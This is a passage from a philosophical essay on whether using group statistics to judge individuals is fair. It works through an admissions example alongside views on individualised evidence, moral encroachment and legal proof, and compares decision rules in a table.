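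Nora might say that the university should judge her on evidence about her, not on statistics. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence about an individual also depends on statistics. The university can learn something from a score of 60 only because people with similar scores have usually had similar abilities. Schauer wrote that what looks like an individual assessment is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes".

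This shows that generalising about people is not always wrong. It doesn't show that every accurate generalisation is fair to use, and Schauer didn't claim that it did. He accepted, for instance, that people may give race more weight than it deserves, which could justify a rule against using it at all. That justification depends on whether people actually do this, and in many of the experiments described earlier they gave the group average too little weight.

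### What treating someone as an individual requires

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, proposed in 2011 that we treat people as individuals if we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A university that looked up Nora's group but did not read her school record would fail this test. But if the group average is accurate and still relevant after the university has read everything else, then under this test the university must also use the average to treat her as an individual.

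Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, make this proposal a matter of degree. We owe people a more thorough search for information when the judgement affects them more, and a less thorough one when the search is more burdensome. In their example, a deadly virus is spreading and the vaccine causes severe discomfort to a few people who are already immune. Doctors may vaccinate everyone if many people would die while they tested for immunity. If the vaccine would kill the immune, the case for testing first is much stronger. Both considerations favour giving Nora another test, because a university place matters a good deal to her and the test is cheap.

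Benjamin Eidelson, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues in his 2015 book *Discrimination and Disrespect* that treating people as individuals partly means giving reasonable weight to the choices through which they have shaped their own lives. If Nora taught herself mathematics at night, the university should take that into account. This explains why ignoring someone's record is insulting, but it doesn't settle what to do if Nora and Ruth have made similar choices but belong to groups with different averages. Liu and Liang add that a person's religion may reflect her choices as much as her actions do, so focusing on choice cannot separate individual evidence from group statistics.

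Liu and Liang also try to make that distinction with an example. Austin, a middle-aged white man, is standing beside a young Chinese woman outside a shopping mall in Shanghai, and a flower seller takes them for a couple. In one version, the seller relies on ten years of company research showing that such pairs are usually couples. In another, the seller has heard Austin say "sweetie" in Chinese and thinks he was talking to the woman, but he was on the phone to his daughter. The seller is wrong both times, but Liu and Liang think Austin could fairly object only to the first reason.

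They argue that evidence is individualised if we can reasonably believe that whatever makes it reliable applies in this person's case. A medical test works because of processes in the patient's own body, and "sweetie" means the same thing when Austin says it as when other speakers do. The frequency of couples in a shopping district, however, is a fact about the district. This answers Schauer, because two pieces of evidence can be equally statistical and still differ in why we trust them.

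This distinction may not give Nora the result she wants, however. If poor schools lower the ability of everyone in her group by 5 points, they have affected her too, so her group counts as individualised evidence. If they instead lower the ability of a fifth of the group by 25 points and don't affect the rest, the average is the same but her group no longer counts. Liu and Liang accept this kind of result. They say that race would be individualised evidence of a person's earnings if a mechanism of racial disadvantage operated on everyone, which they doubt. But Nora has at least as much reason to feel wronged in the first case, where poor schooling has certainly held her back, so the distinction doesn't explain what is unfair.

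Liu and Liang also think individualised evidence should take priority over group statistics of similar strength. In their example, a player called Lin shoots better than everyone else at a basketball trial that is 90 per cent reliable, but 90 per cent of past applicants from his school were not good enough. They think the coaches should mainly trust the trial. If "90 per cent reliable" means the trial is right about nine in ten applicants who are good enough and nine in ten who are not, Bayes' rule gives Lin only a 50 per cent chance of being good enough. A player who did as well but came from a school where half the applicants were good enough would have a 90 per cent chance.

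They argue that Bayesian statisticians often choose starting assumptions that have little influence on the result. Statisticians do that when they know little beforehand, but these coaches have the school's record. If the coaches accept every player like Lin, half will disappoint them. A second trial is a better way to respect Lin. If he does well again, and the errors in the two trials are unrelated, his chance rises from 50 to 90 per cent despite his school.

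### Being 64 per cent sure is not the same as believing

"Judging" Nora could mean three things. The university could have a credence about her, which is a degree of confidence, such as 36 per cent confidence that she is more able than Ruth. It could believe outright that Ruth is more able and stop considering the alternative. Or it could act by giving Ruth the place.

The university's credence is hard to fault if the averages and the reliability are right. Across 1,000 such pairs, the applicant from the group with the higher average would be the more able in about 640, as the university expected. If the university instead believed in every case that this applicant was more able, about 360 of its beliefs would be false.

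*The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) discusses the same problem in law. In one version of the puzzle about unpaid tickets, 499 of 1,000 spectators paid, so each spectator has a 50.1 per cent chance of not having paid. If that were enough to find against one spectator, it would be enough to find against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. We can consistently assign that chance to each spectator, but we can't consistently believe that every one of them didn't pay when we know that some did.

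Several higher courts have refused to rely on statistics alone. In the case of Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler, an American appeals court required specific evidence of how much he had carried on earlier trips and rejected an estimate based partly on other smugglers' loads. The trial judge complained that this requirement had no basis in the rules of evidence. Kotsoglou thinks it is a political choice that reflects respect for personal autonomy and dignity. That seems right, since a court that refuses good statistics will probably make more mistakes and so needs a reason other than accuracy to justify the refusal.

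The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that even credences involve a conflict between fairness and accuracy. People who know how race is related to jobs or crime in their society can ignore that knowledge and predict less accurately. Or they can let it shape their expectations, and then struggle to keep it from distorting how they see individuals. The conflict is mild for the university, whose typical error would grow by about 3 per cent if it ignored applicants' groups, but it could be worse for someone judging a stranger in the street.

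### Do moral stakes raise the standard of evidence?

Some philosophers accept using a group average to estimate how likely something is to be true of a person, but object to believing it outright on that basis. They defend moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence to be justified if it could wrong someone. Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. One of her examples is a waiter who assumes that a black diner will tip badly because black diners tip less on average.

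Bolinger, who discussed the coat check at the Cosmos Club, thinks the problem lies in accepting a claim, which means ruling out the possibility that it is false. She argues that when a claim is about people who are already often misjudged, the evidence must be strong enough to justify the risk of misjudging them again.

Sarah Moss applies similar demands to probabilistic beliefs. Under her rule, which Liu and Liang quote, we should often keep in mind that people "might be an exception to statistical generalizations". If the university has not considered whether Nora is an exception, on Moss's account it may not even know that Ruth is probably more able.

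Georgi Gardiner, a critic of moral encroachment, replies that we don't need moral stakes to explain what is wrong with such beliefs, because they already fail by ordinary standards. This is clear in Nora's case, since nobody should believe outright something that is only 64 per cent likely. It is less clear when the probability is 99 per cent. But before a large lottery is drawn, someone with one ticket should also hesitate to believe that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will and the belief would wrong nobody.

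David Enoch and others propose another purely evidential test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when we would not hold it if it were false. If Ruth were less able than Nora, their groups' averages would not change, and a university that relied on those averages would still believe that Ruth was more able. But if Ruth were less able than she is, she would probably have scored lower. Liu and Liang object that the test also rejects good evidence that happens to mislead, such as the "sweetie" that the flower seller overheard.

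Nora's case is also a problem for moral encroachment. The university can wrong either applicant by mistake, because whoever is wrongly thought less able loses the place. Higher stakes would then rule out believing that either applicant is less able, and the university would have no view about whom to admit. Bolinger can answer that the stakes are unequal if people from Nora's group keep losing places in this way. But then the same evidence might justify a belief about an applicant with five other offers and not about one with none, which is an odd view of evidence. The lack of other offers makes more sense as a reason to be careful about what we do to the second applicant.

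### Who should get the last place?

The university can't avoid acting, because leaving the place empty would also be a decision. It could toss a coin, use the group averages or give both applicants another test. The table shows the expected ability of the person admitted under each option, assuming the second test is as reliable as the first and the two tests' errors are unrelated.

| How the university decides | Expected ability |
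|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 56.3 |
| Admit Ruth because of her group's average | 57.5 |
| Admit whoever scores higher on a second test | 58.0 |
| Use both tests and the group averages | 58.2 |

Giving applicants a second test and ignoring their groups works better than using group averages without a second test. Once a university has the second score, adding the averages gains only about another 0.1 points, so it loses very little by leaving groups out.

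If there is no time for another test, the university has to give up more to be fair. Tossing a coin lowers the expected ability of the student it admits by 1.25 points compared with admitting Ruth, or an eighth of a standard deviation in test scores, but it gives Nora an even chance. If every university broke ties by group, people like her would lose every tie, including the 36 per cent in which they were the more able applicant. I think the loss in expected ability is acceptable for a university place. It would be harder to defend if the university were choosing a surgeon, because patients would bear the consequences of the less accurate choice.

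No examination shows when someone will die, so the Los Angeles pension fund could only charge its members by the group average or share the cost among them. Sharing the cost did not make its predictions less accurate, because the fund could still use accurate figures for men and women to work out how much money it needed, as long as it did not charge women more.
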